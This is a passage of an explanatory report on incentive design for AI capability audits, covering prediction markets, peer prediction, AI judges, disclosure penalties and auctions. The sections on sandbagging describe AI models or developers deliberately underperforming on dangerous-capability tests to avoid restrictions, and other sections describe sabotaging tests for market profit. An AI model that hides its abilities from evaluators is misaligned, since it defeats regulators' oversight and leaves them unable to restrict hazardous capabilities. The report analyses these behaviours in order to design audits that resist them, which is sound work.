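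The regulator can lose up to $138.63 on each tested question, 20 times the usual maximum. Its maximum loss for the whole audit stays at $2,773 if it always draws exactly 20 questions. If it instead gives each question a separate 5% chance of being drawn, it could in principle draw all 400 and lose $55,452.

The larger stakes also make a cautious firm hedge. A firm that would pay 50 cents to escape an even bet of $10 shows fairly mild caution. When it believes the probability is 0.9, it reports 0.88 if every question counts at *b* = $10, but only 0.68 if 5% of questions count at *b* = $200. A fixed prize for naming the correct side avoids the hedging, but the regulator must also multiply the prize by 20, from $16.67 to $333.

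The draw has to be unpredictable. If agents suspect that the regulator will skip the expensive tests, they will save their strong models for questions with cheap tests. The regulator can still test some questions more often than others, as long as it divides each payment by that question's chance of selection. A question with a 20% chance of selection pays five times the normal amount, and one with a 2% chance pays 50 times.

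### When prices decide what to test

Testing a random sample uses laboratory time on questions whose answers are nearly certain. The regulator would rather look at the prices first and test where the danger seems greatest, but that gives traders a reason to distort the prices.

Suppose the regulator can test only one of two models and picks the one the market considers more likely to pass a test for a hazardous capability. The price is 0.6 for model A and 0.8 for model B, while the firm believes the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.8. If the firm reports honestly, it raises the price of model A to 0.7, but the regulator still tests model B and cancels all bets on model A, so the firm earns nothing. If the firm also pushes the price of model B down to 0.69, the regulator tests model A instead. At *b* = $10, the firm then expects to earn 22 cents on model A and loses nothing on model B, because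 the regulator cancels those bets. The regulator has then tested the less dangerous model and has a false price for the other.

The probabilities come from an example in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, about a manager deciding which of two software developers to hire. A decision market, proposed by Robin Hanson, runs one prediction market for each possible action and cancels the markets for actions not taken. Chen and colleagues prove that such a market can make honest prediction strictly the best choice only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final prices. If the regulator will certainly not test model B, an agent's reports about model B cannot affect its payment, so the agent has no reason to report what it believes.

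When every action has some chance of being chosen, Chen and colleagues divide an ordinary proper score by the chance of the chosen action. An action with chance *d* and score *s* then contributes *d* × *s*/*d* = *s* to the agent's expected payment, so the agent can't gain by changing *d*. For example, the regulator could test the higher-priced model 95% of the time, multiplying payments by 1.05, and the other model 5% of the time, multiplying payments by 20. The firm now expects to earn 22 cents for correcting model A's price, whatever happens to model B's price, and to lose 31 cents if it pushes model B's price down to 0.69.

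The regulator can therefore let prices guide its testing if every question has some minimum chance, above zero, of being tested. The smaller that minimum, the more the regulator can lose. For a question that starts at 0.5 with *b* = $10, the maximum loss is $139 at a 5% chance, $693 at 1% and $6,931 at 0.1%.

The same theorem makes it hard to run markets on what would happen after a model's release. To keep the incentive strict, the regulator would sometimes have to release a model that traders consider very dangerous. Randomizing laboratory tests is much safer than randomizing releases.

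*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) avoids randomization by asking a single expert which action to take. The regulator could ask one auditor which model to put through the hazardous test, and promise the auditor $100 if that model passes. An auditor with the beliefs above expects $80 from recommending model B and $70 from recommending model A, so it recommends B. This gives the regulator a good choice of test, but no reliable probability for the models it leaves untested.

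Both methods assume that the expert doesn't care which action the regulator takes, but a developer does. Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed compensating such an expert for its losses when the decision goes against it. If a release were worth $10 million to the developer, the regulator would have to pay about that much for an honest report that blocked it.

### Settling with the traders' own test questions

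In the evidence market of Hossain and colleagues, where traders submit test questions as well as beliefs, the submissions can settle the bets. The regulator announces a number *K* in advance. Once it has accepted *K* questions, it works out *θ*ᵢ, the fraction of them that model *i* answers correctly, and draws the winner by lottery:

P(model *i* wins) = e^(*θ*ᵢ/*τ*) / Σⱼ e^(*θ*ⱼ/*τ*)

The temperature *τ* controls how much chance matters. If the higher score always won, a trader could sometimes reverse a close result by withholding a few questions. Under the lottery, each question changes the odds only slightly. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader holding *m* questions can change the winning probabilities it assigns by at most *m*/(*τK*) in total, across all the models. With two models, each probability changes by at most half of that.

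The table shows what this protection costs. It assumes that one model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly and the other 60%, and that one trader holds ten of the questions. The last column shows how much an agent that already knew both scores would expect to earn, with a starting price of 0.5 and *b* = $10.

| Temperature | Better model wins | Limit on the shift from withholding | Earnings from knowing both scores |
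|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 99.3% | None | $6.53 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 25 percentage points | $1.11 |
| 1 | 52.5% | 2.5 percentage points | $0.01 |

A temperature high enough to make withholding harmless also removes almost all the reward for a good forecast. The regulator needs a temperature of about 2.6 to guarantee that the trader in the table gains no more than $1 by withholding questions. At that temperature, the better model wins only 51% of the time, and nobody would run an expensive forecasting model to earn one cent. The proof uses loose bounds, so a lower temperature may work in practice.

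Hossain and colleagues point out that the principal can ignore the lottery when using the results and compare the models' scores on the collected questions. For a regulator, these questions may well be more useful than the market price.

Questions also earn money, because the scale *b*(*R*) falls as *R*, the quality of all the questions so far, rises. A trader who moves the probability of the eventual winner from *q*_old to *q*_new receives

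*b*(*R*_new) ln *q*_new − *b*(*R*_old) ln *q*_old.

On average, this equals the usual reward for an improved forecast at the old *b*, plus the reduction in *b* multiplied by the entropy of the new forecast, which measures its uncertainty. A question that lowers *b* by $1 earns 33 cents when the price is 0.9 and 69 cents when it is 0.5, so questions earn the most when the answer is least clear. However, each accepted question reduces the reward for later forecasts. If *b* starts at $20 and the first questions lower it to $10, an agent that arrives afterwards has no reason to spend an extra $5 on the strong model.

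All the questions and forecasts together can earn at most *b* ln 2, where *b* is the initial value. If *b* starts at $10, that is $6.93, or less than four cents for each of 200 questions. Hossain and colleagues treat questions as free to produce and leave their cost as an open problem. If good questions cost experts $50 each to write, 200 of them cost $10,000, and *b* would have to start at $14,427 or more to cover that, even if the forecasts earned nothing.

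The suggested quality score divides the number of models that fail a question by the number that pass it. With six models, a question that only one can answer scores 5, and one that five can answer scores 0.2. This works for ranking models, but an audit of one model's abilities would need a different score, because a hazardous task that all six can do scores 0 even though a regulator would badly want to know about it.

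The regulator must also reject wrong, irrelevant and duplicate questions. Hossain and colleagues use a language model for this. A trader who disagrees with a decision can bid for the right to challenge it by putting up money and a written counter-argument. If the language model reverses its decision, the trader gets the money back with a small reward. Otherwise, the trader loses the money. Hossain and colleagues don't let traders vote on each other's questions, because a trader with a bet on model A would approve only the questions that favour model A, and one planning to trade later would reject every question to keep *b* high.

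### Paying agents for agreeing with one another

Without a test or a set of questions, the regulator can compare agents' reports. Peer prediction pays an agent according to how its report relates to another agent's. In the simplest version, both earn money when they give the same answer. This rewards an agent for saying what it expects the others to say. If an agent uses its strong model to find an unusual way for the audited model to break into the network, but expects the others to answer "no", it can expect to earn more by answering "no" too. Agents can also earn the full payment without running any model if they all answer "no" to every question.

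Correlated agreement is a refined version that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. An agent gains a point if it and its peer give the same answer to a question, and loses a point if its answer to a second question matches the peer's answer to a third. Two agents that always answer "no" gain and lose a point every time, so they earn nothing. The table gives the firm's average score when half the correct answers are "yes" and the two agents' errors are independent.

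| | Peer runs its strong model | Peer runs its cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| Firm runs its strong model | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Firm runs its cheap model | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Firm always answers "no" | 0 | 0 |

At $50 a point, the strong model earns the firm an extra $12 a question if its peer also runs a strong one, but only $3 if its peer runs a cheap one. If the strong model costs $5 more, neither agent gains by switching alone, whether both run strong models or both run cheap ones. A rival's strong model makes the firm's own more valuable under peer prediction, but less valuable under a market scoring rule. Peer prediction can therefore remove the duplication problem, but agents may all settle on their cheap models, and the regulator would have trouble noticing because their answers would still agree more often than chance.

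*Incentives for Federated Learning* (Liu and Wei, 2020) applies correlated agreement to hypothesis elicitation, in which each agent submits a trained model instead of individual answers. The principal runs the submitted models on the same inputs and pays agents for agreement beyond chance. Submitting the model one actually has is an equilibrium, so it is an agent's best choice if the others do the same. A regulator using this method could reuse the forecasting models in later audits, but agents would have to hand them over.

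But a more accurate model doesn't always earn more. Liu and Wei prove that it does for yes-or-no questions when both answers are equally common and the models' errors are independent given the true answer. Hazardous abilities are usually rarer than that. If only 10% of the answers are "yes", a model that always says "no" is 90% accurate and scores zero. A model that is right on 80% of the "yes" questions and 80% of the "no" questions is only 80% accurate but scores higher. A regulator looking for dangerous models might prefer scoring that favors the second model.

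Liu and Wei tested their scores on two standard image-recognition datasets, using a weaker and a stronger neural network as each other's peers. On the harder dataset, the networks were 62.46% and 76.89% accurate. The scores, which were calculated without the correct labels, generally fell as the researchers randomly changed more of a network's answers, up to half. So spoiling a model's answers is usually unprofitable, but no agent in the experiment could choose which network to train or had to pay for training it.

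Collusion is harder to prevent. If honest agents hold the best possible model, the mechanism tolerates colluders as long as they make up less than half of the participants. The limit is lower if the honest agents' models are weaker. For example, it falls to 20% if the best possible model is right 90% of the time and theirs are right only 60% of the time. An audit may attract only a handful of auditors, so one firm with several accounts could exceed the limit.

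Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, combine peer prediction with a market. Agents report in turn, each seeing all earlier reports, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The last report then takes the place of the answer. If it is *r*, an agent that moved the price from *q*_old to *q*_new receives

*b* [*r* ln(*q*_new/*q*_old) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*_new)/(1 − *q*_old))].

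The last few agents receive a flat fee instead. None of them knows that the market is about to close, so they still have a reason to report honestly. Agents that repeat the current price earn nothing.

If everyone is honest, the last report uses all the earlier information, and on average it equals the firm's own belief. The firm therefore expects the same $3.68 from its strong model as in a market that settles on the truth, apart from the chance that it is one of the last few agents. But a false report can mislead the last agent. Suppose the firm runs its cheap model, gets 0.6 and reports 0.9, and later agents assume that the number came from a strong model. If only one more agent reports, using a strong model with independent errors, the firm expects to earn $1.11 instead of the 20 cents it would expect from reporting 0.6. If two such agents follow, it expects to lose $1.06. This is why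 Srinivasan and colleagues pay the last few agents a flat fee, so that several others report between each agent with a bet and the agent whose report settles it.

Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes a large pool of informed, risk-neutral agents with the same starting beliefs, whose signals are independent given the true answer. Auditors that use the same base model don't meet the last condition. When they share a mistake, each confirms it for the next, and the market pays them all for the wrong answer. Srinivasan and colleagues report that experiments with peer prediction in general have had mixed results.

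### AI systems as judges

A regulator could instead ask an AI system to read the evidence and decide the answer. Kota (2026) tested this in a Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, using 1,189 Kalshi questions whose answers were already known. Three language models read the same search results for each question and decided whether the event had happened.

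| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 82.42% |
| Majority vote of three models | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after reading each other's arguments | 76.11% |

The weighted vote beat the best single model by 1.01 percentage points, or 12 questions. Voting helped so little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models read each other's arguments made them less accurate, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The third model is GPT-5 Nano in the text of the thesis but GPT-4o in its results tables. None of the three is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so current systems may well do better.

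An error rate of almost 17% would greatly weaken the incentive to use a strong model. If the judge's errors are random and the firm believes the right answer is "yes" with probability 0.9, the judge will say "yes" with probability 0.77, so the firm should report 0.77. At *b* = $10, the firm's strong model now earns $1.51 a question and its cheap one earns 9 cents. The strong model's advantage falls from $3.48 to $1.42, so *b* has to exceed about $35, instead of $14.37, before the firm will spend the extra $5.

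The judge's errors are worse when agents can predict them. An agent is paid for forecasting the judge's verdict, so a forecasting model that makes the same mistakes as the judge can earn more than one that is right about the audited model. The cheapest way to build a model that shares the judge's mistakes may be to use the judge's own base model.

The three judge models were much more reliable when they all agreed with high confidence. They did so on 47% of the questions and were right on 97.87% of those. Kota suggests settling such questions automatically and sending the rest to people. That accuracy figure comes from the same questions the rule was based on, so it might be lower on new ones. The questions were also very different from audit questions. Most were about politics, sport and entertainment, where news reports state the outcome, and only ten were about science and technology.

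In an audit, some of the people giving the judge evidence would have a reason to be selective. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which one fact raises the probability of an event from 10% to 40%, and a second fact brings it back down to 20%. The first might be that the audited model broke into a network, and the second that the network had no password. A seller paid for how much its information appears to improve the judge's forecast, using a logarithmic score with *b* = $10, would earn $13.86 for revealing only the first fact and $6.93 for revealing both.

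Their remedy is to let the judge buy further information before deciding what the first piece is worth, then buy more to assess that information, up to a fixed depth. They prove that a judge who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer should expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that bases the final decision only on information the judge has bought. For information that takes a lot of work to produce, they propose a separate mechanism that pays each contributor according to the judge's final estimate of how much its contribution helped. This can fail when a correct finding has a misleading rebuttal that is easy to produce but takes a lot of work to answer. Nobody will then report the finding, since the rebuttal would make it look worthless. Safety findings could easily have this problem, because a developer can dispute in an afternoon a result that took an auditor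 weeks to establish.

For questions that a laboratory can test, the regulator can correct the judge's errors by testing a random sample. It first pays every bet according to the judge's verdict. If it tests 5% of the questions, it then adds, for each bet on those questions, 20 times the difference between what the bet should have paid and what it did pay. The expected payment is the same as if the regulator had tested every question, so agents should forecast the truth and ignore the judge's habits.

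This is better than random testing alone only if the judge is accurate enough. With a judge that is right 97.87% of the time, the standard deviation of the firm's earnings is $15.45 a question, less than half the $33.56 under random testing alone. With a judge that is right 83.43% of the time, the standard deviation is $39.54, so the regulator would do better without the judge.

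## When will a developer show everything its model can do?

The regulator can test a sample of questions to measure how well the submitted model performed, but the model may be capable of better. The security firm leaves its strong forecasting model idle only when running it costs more than it earns. The developer of the audited model has much more at stake, because the results affect what it can sell.

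### Reasons to look strong and reasons to look weak

Developers want high scores on tests whose results customers and investors read, such as programming benchmarks, because those scores can bring sales and investment and move the company up a public ranking. But a high score on a test of hazardous ability can delay the release, oblige the company to pay for safeguards, and become evidence against it if the model later helps someone do harm. A company may therefore want the same model to solve every task on the programming benchmark and fail most of the 20 network exercises, although the two draw on many of the same skills.

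The leading companies already link release to test results. Bergemann and colleagues quote the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which all require stronger safeguards as a model's measured capability rises. Governments also use thresholds. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) warns that a model that can selectively suppress its abilities could avoid mandatory evaluations, reporting requirements and limits on deployment.

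Either a developer or its model can sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform on a test. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a developer could train its model to do this on tests of dangerous capabilities. A model might also do it unprompted. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a model that deliberately underperforms during an audit and shows dangerous abilities once it is in use. Possible signs include uneven results on equally difficult tasks and correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. Comparing a model's scores on a dangerous-capability test and a programming benchmark may not reveal sandbagging, because models can fail dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general scores, as Bergemann and colleagues note.

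Concealment can arise without anyone planning it. Bergemann and colleagues describe how repeated selection can favour misbehaviour that escapes detection. If a developer retrains every version that alarms the testers and keeps the first one that doesn't, that version may have abilities the tests miss.

### The disclosure condition

Suppose the developer knows that its model can pass the hazardous test. Let *L* be what the resulting restrictions would cost it, *R* the reward for full disclosure, *q* the chance that the regulator detects concealment, and *P* the penalty if it does. A developer that discloses ends up with *R* − *L*, and one that conceals expects −*qP*. Full disclosure therefore pays when

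*R* + *qP* ≥ *L*.

With a $50 million loss, a $1 million reward and a 20% chance of detection, the condition in millions of dollars is 1 + 0.2*P* ≥ 50, so the penalty must be at least $245 million. Without the reward, it would have to be at least $250 million. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty for other cases.

| Chance of detection | No reward | $1 million reward | $25 million reward |
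|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,000 million | $980 million | $500 million |
| 20% | $250 million | $245 million | $125 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $98 million | $50 million |
| 80% | $62.5 million | $61.3 million | $31.3 million |

A reward that is small compared with the commercial stakes hardly changes the developer's choice. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to 25% would cut the necessary penalty by $49 million, about ten times as much as the $1 million reward does. Better detection also helps when the developer can't pay a large fine. If the company has only $100 million to lose, the regulator needs a 49% chance of catching it, however large the official fine is.

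A reward would have to be $50 million to work on its own. The regulator would also have to pay it to developers who would have disclosed anyway, and a company whose restrictions cost it less than $50 million might build a hazardous model to collect the reward.

The $245 million is the developer's total loss when the regulator catches it. If the regulator then imposes the original restrictions in full, those cost the developer $50 million, so the fine need only be $195 million. But if the model has already been on sale for most of its useful life, the restrictions cost the developer little, and the fine has to be closer to the full $245 million.

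The chance of detection also depends on how much the developer hides. If restrictions begin at 8 exercises out of 20, a developer whose model can finish 12 can avoid them by having it finish only 7. A shortfall of 5 exercises is probably harder to detect than a complete failure, so a regulator that estimates *q* from blatant cases will set the penalty too low.

Penalizing only knowing concealment lets a developer honestly submit a low score if it never tries hard to bring out its model's abilities. A penalty for any ability that turns up later removes the advantage of not looking, and it gives the developer a reason to check whether the model is sandbagging on its own. But it also punishes developers who looked carefully and missed something. That could happen often, since *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* calls the science of drawing out a model's capabilities nascent.

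### Concealing without counterfeiting

Bergemann and colleagues ask what a principal can achieve when an agent can hide abilities but can't fake them. Their agent is the AI system itself. Its type covers what it wants, which actions it can take, what it believes about the world and how much more it will learn. The interaction has four steps:

1. The agent, which knows its type, reports one of the types it can pass for. In practice, it may do this through its test scores.
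2. The principal recommends a plan of action and attaches a reward to each action. It can prohibit an action by making the reward infinitely negative.
3. The agent privately learns something about the situation it is in.
4. The agent acts, and may ignore the recommendation.

The principal has to prevent combined deviations, in which an agent sandbags to get loose permissions and then misuses them. Bergemann and colleagues prove a revelation principle that lets the principal search only among schemes in which agents report their types honestly and follow the recommendations. These schemes can achieve whatever any scheme of tests, interviews and permissions can.

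Suppose that under some complicated scheme, a model able to finish 12 exercises does best by finishing only 5. The principal can replace the scheme with one that asks the model how many exercises it can finish and, when the answer is 12, grants the permissions that a score of 5 would have earned. The model no longer gains by hiding anything, and the outcome is unchanged. An honest answer doesn't make the principal safer, because getting it may require giving the model what it would have gained by sandbagging.

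The proof assumes that if model A can pass for model B, and B can pass for C, then A can pass for C. This could fail in an audit. Suppose the regulator knows how much computing went into each model and would disbelieve a score far below what that implies. A model that can finish 12 exercises can pass for one that finishes 8, which can pass for one that finishes 5, but the strongest model can't pass for the weakest. The regulator wants to restrict only the strongest. If it releases models that score 8, the strongest model's developer will lower its score to 8 to get it released. If it releases only models that score 5 or less, the middle model's developer will lower its score to 5, but the strongest model can't credibly score that low. The regulator then restricts only the strongest model, as it wanted, but only because the developer of a harmless model hid some of its ability. No scheme in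 which every developer shows everything its model can do would do as well.

*Score-based mechanisms* (2024) gives the general reason for such failures of the revelation principle. When one type can imitate another, it also matters whom that second type can imitate. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that when the principle fails, finding the best mechanism is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows), even with only two outcomes, such as release and restriction.

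### The sandbagging example

Bergemann and colleagues then apply the framework to an AI whose permissions depend on its test score. The right action is a number *θ*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, that only the AI observes. If the AI takes action *a*, the human loses (*a* − *θ*)². The AI prefers *θ* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. An AI of capability *c* can take any action up to *c*. After the test, the human sets a cap *ā* on the AI's actions, such as a spending limit.

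The AI takes the smallest of *θ* + *b*, *c* and *ā*. When the model is capable enough to reach the cap, the cap binds whenever *θ* is above *ā* − *b*. Raising it slightly changes the human's expected payoff at the rate

∫ from *ā* − *b* to 1 of 2(*θ* − *ā*) d*θ* = (1 − *ā*)² − *b*²,

which is zero at *ā* = 1 − *b*. A human who knew both traits would therefore set the cap at 1 − *b*, or at *c* if the model can't reach that far. More biased models get tighter caps.

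The human sees only the score, and a model can always score below its true capability. If a lower score earned a looser cap, the model would sandbag to get it. To prevent this, the cap must never fall as the demonstrated capability rises. The table uses two of the paper's bias formulas, and its last column assumes that capabilities between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely.

| Capability | Ideal cap if bias is 0.5 − 0.4*c* | Ideal cap if bias is 0.4*c* − 0.1 | Best workable cap if bias is 0.4*c* − 0.1 |
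|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

When more capable models are less biased, the ideal cap rises with capability. No model gains by sandbagging, so the human does as well as if they knew each model's capability and bias. When more capable models are more biased, the ideal cap eventually falls, and the most capable model would sandbag to get a cap of 0.78 instead of 0.70. The human's best option is then a single cap for all models, so they would do equally well without testing capability. That cap is about 0.75 here, which the weakest model in the table can't reach anyway. If bias first rises and then falls with capability, the best schedule gives the same cap to a range of middling models and a higher cap to models that prove they are very capable.

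These results assume that a known formula ties bias to capability, so the test score reveals both. They also assume that the designer can enforce the cap, keeps its promises, and uses no fines or money rewards. The exact caps depend on the squared losses and on the AI observing *θ* perfectly. Bergemann and colleagues call the example deliberately stylized. Nobody knows whether bias in real models rises or falls with capability.

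A regulator auditing for hazardous abilities is probably closer to the unfavourable case, even if the models have no bias, because it wants to restrict models that could do harm in the wrong hands. Without rewards or penalties, the disclosure condition becomes *L* ≤ 0, so showing more must never leave the developer worse off. This is the same as requiring a cap that never falls. Bergemann and colleagues' designer has to accept this requirement, but a regulator dealing with a company can avoid it by paying rewards or imposing fines, at the prices in the earlier table.

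*Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) studies a similar problem outside AI, in which agents can undersell their projects but not oversell them, and a principal can't directly punish underselling. The paper suggests that these conditions may explain why organisations select projects with simple cutoffs. Unlike the developer of a hazardous model, these agents have a reason to show good evidence, because they want their projects chosen.

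Audits also repeat, and the result of one can change the permissions a model gets later. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework to repeated audits and treats future permissions as an incentive in their own right. Suppose a developer that discloses now expects $30 million from wider access later, once its safeguards have worked for a while. Its net loss falls from $50 million to $20 million, and the penalty needed at a 20% chance of detection falls from $245 million to $95 million. The promise of wider access has to be credible, because a developer that expects the regulator to use its disclosure to justify tighter limits next year will include the loss from those limits in *L*.

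### Betting on a result and then causing it

If the developer may trade, the market itself can become part of *R*. Suppose the price of a pass is *x*, nobody trades afterwards, and the developer can make its model pass or fail. By arranging a pass and moving the price close to 1, it earns almost *b* ln(1/*x*). By arranging a failure and moving the price close to 0, it earns almost *b* ln(1/(1 − *x*)). The market therefore pays it

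*b* ln((1 − *x*)/*x*)

more for showing the ability than for hiding it. At *b* = $10, the difference is $21.97 when the price is 0.1, zero when it is 0.5, and −$21.97 when it is 0.9. The market rewards disclosure only when other traders underrate the model. If they already suspect that it is dangerous, the market pays the developer to sabotage it. Even at a price of 0.1, *b* would have to be about $22.8 million to offset a $50 million loss from restrictions.

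*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models a trader who takes a position and then pays to push the value that settles the bet. Cost limits such manipulation in most markets, but a developer can make its own model fail for almost nothing. The low cost of sabotage is a reason to be careful with older results, because earlier work on traders with outside incentives assumed that all actions cost a trader the same, according to *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019).

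Two insiders can share the profit without communicating. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, study a market in which two people trade in turn and then each cast a vote, and the average vote settles the bets. In an audit, the two might be the developer and a contractor that builds the model's tools, each controlling half the score. Once the first trader has moved the price above 0.5, voting "yes" is her best choice. The second trader can then join her or vote against her, and under the logarithmic rule, joining her pays if she left the price at 0.8 or below.

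If she thinks he is more likely to vote "yes", she therefore moves the price to exactly 0.8, and he moves it to 1. At *b* = $10, she earns $4.70 and he earns $2.23, for a total of $6.93, the most the regulator can lose. The final price predicts the outcome perfectly, but only because the traders chose the outcome to match it. The regulator learns almost nothing from it about what the model could have done.

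Chakraborty and Das find that the first trader reveals her real estimate only if the second is likely enough to stay out of the market. In one of their examples, which uses the quadratic rule, the probability that the second trader stays out has to exceed 95%. Barring one of two insiders from trading would therefore help if the ban almost always worked and the barred insider still voted honestly.

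Another option is to change the payment rule. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) characterize the scoring rules that never reward an agent for an action that harms the principal, such as sabotaging a product release. On a yes-or-no question, adding a fixed bonus for a pass achieves this and, like a fixed fee, doesn't affect honesty. With a quadratic rule that pays up to $10, a $10 bonus ensures that a pass earns the agent at least as much as a failure. But every trader who could influence the test would need this protection, and Shi and colleagues show that with *n* agents it can cost the principal on the order of *n* times as much as an ordinary mechanism. The bonus also removes only the profit from betting on failure, so the developer would still have the $50 million reason to fail.

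### Trading to influence the regulator

A developer may also trade at a loss to protect its reputation or to influence a decision that the regulator will base on the price. *Market manipulation with outside incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2014) analyzes a logarithmic market with two traders, in which the first earns extra money outside the market if the final price moves in the direction she wants. The paper's example is a drug company that wants a high price so that a public health agency will expect a bad flu season. A developer, by contrast, usually wants a low price on a hazardous ability.

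Suppose the developer of a weak model believes the probability of a pass is 0.3, and the developer of a strong one believes it is 0.7. Each gains $5 outside the market if others believe its model is weak rather than strong, and *b* is $10. If the developer of the strong model reports 0.3, it gives up $3.39 in expected market earnings to gain $5. It will therefore lie, and other traders will stop believing reports of 0.3.

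The developer of the weak model can restore trust by moving its report further, to 0.22. This costs it 17 cents in expectation, while the same report would cost the developer of the strong model $5.24, more than it could gain. Anyone who sees 0.22 can therefore conclude that the model is weak. Chen and colleagues prove that such a signal exists exactly when the trader with the favourable news is willing to move its report at least as far as the trader with the unfavourable news. Even then, in other equilibria both traders make the same report and the market loses information.

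The signal becomes very expensive at realistic stakes. If passing for weak is worth $50 million and the regulator doesn't allow prices below 0.01, the developer of the strong model would be willing to report 0.01 unless *b* exceeded about $19.1 million. With *b* that high, the developer of the weak model would have to give up about $14.9 million in expected earnings to be believed.

The signal also works only if other traders know about the outside stake. Chen and colleagues prove that if the stake is large enough and traders are unsure whether it exists, no equilibrium reveals all the information. In an audit, traders will know that the developer has a stake, but they may not know how large it is. The compensation that Boutilier proposed in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) has the same problem. It works only if the principal knows the expert's stake, as Huang and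 Shoham point out in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2014).

### Bans, limits and other traders

Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator who cares only about the price and not about losing money. A developer with $50 million at stake in a $10 market fits this description fairly well. If the other traders know who the manipulator is, they ignore its trades, and it can distort the final price only by trading last. If nobody suspects it, it does the most damage by imitating an honest trader with the most extreme information possible.

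A regulator should therefore identify the developer's trades publicly and never let it trade last. But if a developer that knows the answer trades early, and others believe it, it can move the price all the way to the answer. Outside auditors then have nothing left to earn, so they won't run their strong models. If an auditor with a strong model trades before an honest developer, the auditor still earns $3.68 on average and the developer earns $3.25. The regulator could base its decision only on the price just before the developer's trade. The developer would then have no reason to distort the price to influence the decision, but the regulator would be deciding without the best-informed trader's information.

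Banning the developer from trading removes the profit from sabotage and keeps outside auditors from competing with an insider. The ban is hard to enforce against employees, investors and contractors who use accounts in other names. It also doesn't stop sandbagging, because the developer's main reason to hide capabilities lies outside the market.

Position limits have a similar weakness. A limit that caps the developer's losses at $10,000 also keeps it from making much money from a failure it has arranged. But the developer of a strong model would gladly lose $10,000 to make its model look weak, so the developer of a weak model can no longer prove its honesty by trading at a loss.

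Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in one turn. Honest traders usually finish expressing their views before a manipulator with an extreme target does, so the regulator can stop the market when only one trader still has something to reveal. In simulations with two to four traders, the best limits cut the distortion by as much as 90%. The method worked worst when the honest traders' information was almost as extreme as the manipulator's. Smaller limits also require many more rounds of trading and delay the reward for accuracy. If an agent can move the price by only 0.1 per turn, using a strong model that forecasts 0.9 earns it an expected $1.42 on its first turn instead of $3.68. A rival may then infer the rest of the forecast and take the remaining profit.

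Other traders may correct a manipulated price, because correcting it is profitable. In a laboratory experiment by Hanson and others, which Chen and colleagues describe, half the participants earned extra money if prices rose. These participants tried to raise prices, but the others were willing to sell at lower ones, and the final forecasts were no less accurate. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts that a manipulated price will only partly recover, drifting back more slowly as it nears its old value, and that markets with more traders will be harder to manipulate. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates a rich, biased trader among others who partly follow the price, to study when such a trader can temporarily keep the price away from what the evidence supports. An audit market would have few traders, and the developer would know things about its model that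 none of them could check.

Manipulation also gives the security firm no more reason to use a better forecasting model. Suppose the developer always pushes the price from 0.5 to 0.1 and the firm knows that these trades carry no information. At *b* = $10, the firm then earns an average of $8.79 a question with its strong model, up from $3.68, and $5.31 with its cheap one, up from $0.20. The strong model's advantage is still $3.48, because the firm could earn the extra $5.11 without running any model, by moving the price back to 0.5.

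## Can auctions, licences and audit rewards bring out better models?

A regulator can avoid manipulated prices by setting the rewards itself instead of using an open market. It can offer developers a prize for exceeding a minimum standard, sell licences that are worth buying only for developers who expect to pass a test, or pay auditors for careful work. The prize and the licence are meant to bring out a *compliant* model, one that meets the regulator's standard, which may not be the developer's most capable model or even its safest.

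### A prize for exceeding the minimum

If a regulator sets a pass mark and can measure compliance exactly, a developer will spend just enough to reach it. Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024), in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, propose an auction that gives developers a reason to go further:

1. The regulator announces a minimum compliance score, a deadline and an extra reward, such as a tax credit or a faster review.
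2. Each developer decides how much to spend on making its model compliant, and submits the result.
3. The regulator rejects every model below the minimum and allows the others to be released.
4. It pairs the accepted models at random and gives the extra reward to the developer of the more compliant model in each pair.

Economists call this an all-pay auction, because every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. Here the bid is the money spent on compliance, which a developer can't recover if it loses.

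Suppose reaching the minimum costs $4 million, and every developer expects to earn $10 million from releasing its model. The extra reward is worth a different amount to each of them, equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $2 million, and each knows only its own value, *v*. Let *β*(*v*) be what a developer with value *v* spends in equilibrium. A developer that spends *β*(*z*), as if its value were *z*, beats a rival whose value is below *z*, which happens with probability *z*/2. In millions of dollars, it expects to earn

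10 + *v* · *z*/2 − *β*(*z*).

In equilibrium, the best choice of *z* is the developer's true value. The slope, *v*/2 − *β*′(*z*), must therefore be zero at *z* = *v*, so *β*′(*v*) = *v*/2. A developer that doesn't care about the reward spends only the $4 million, which gives

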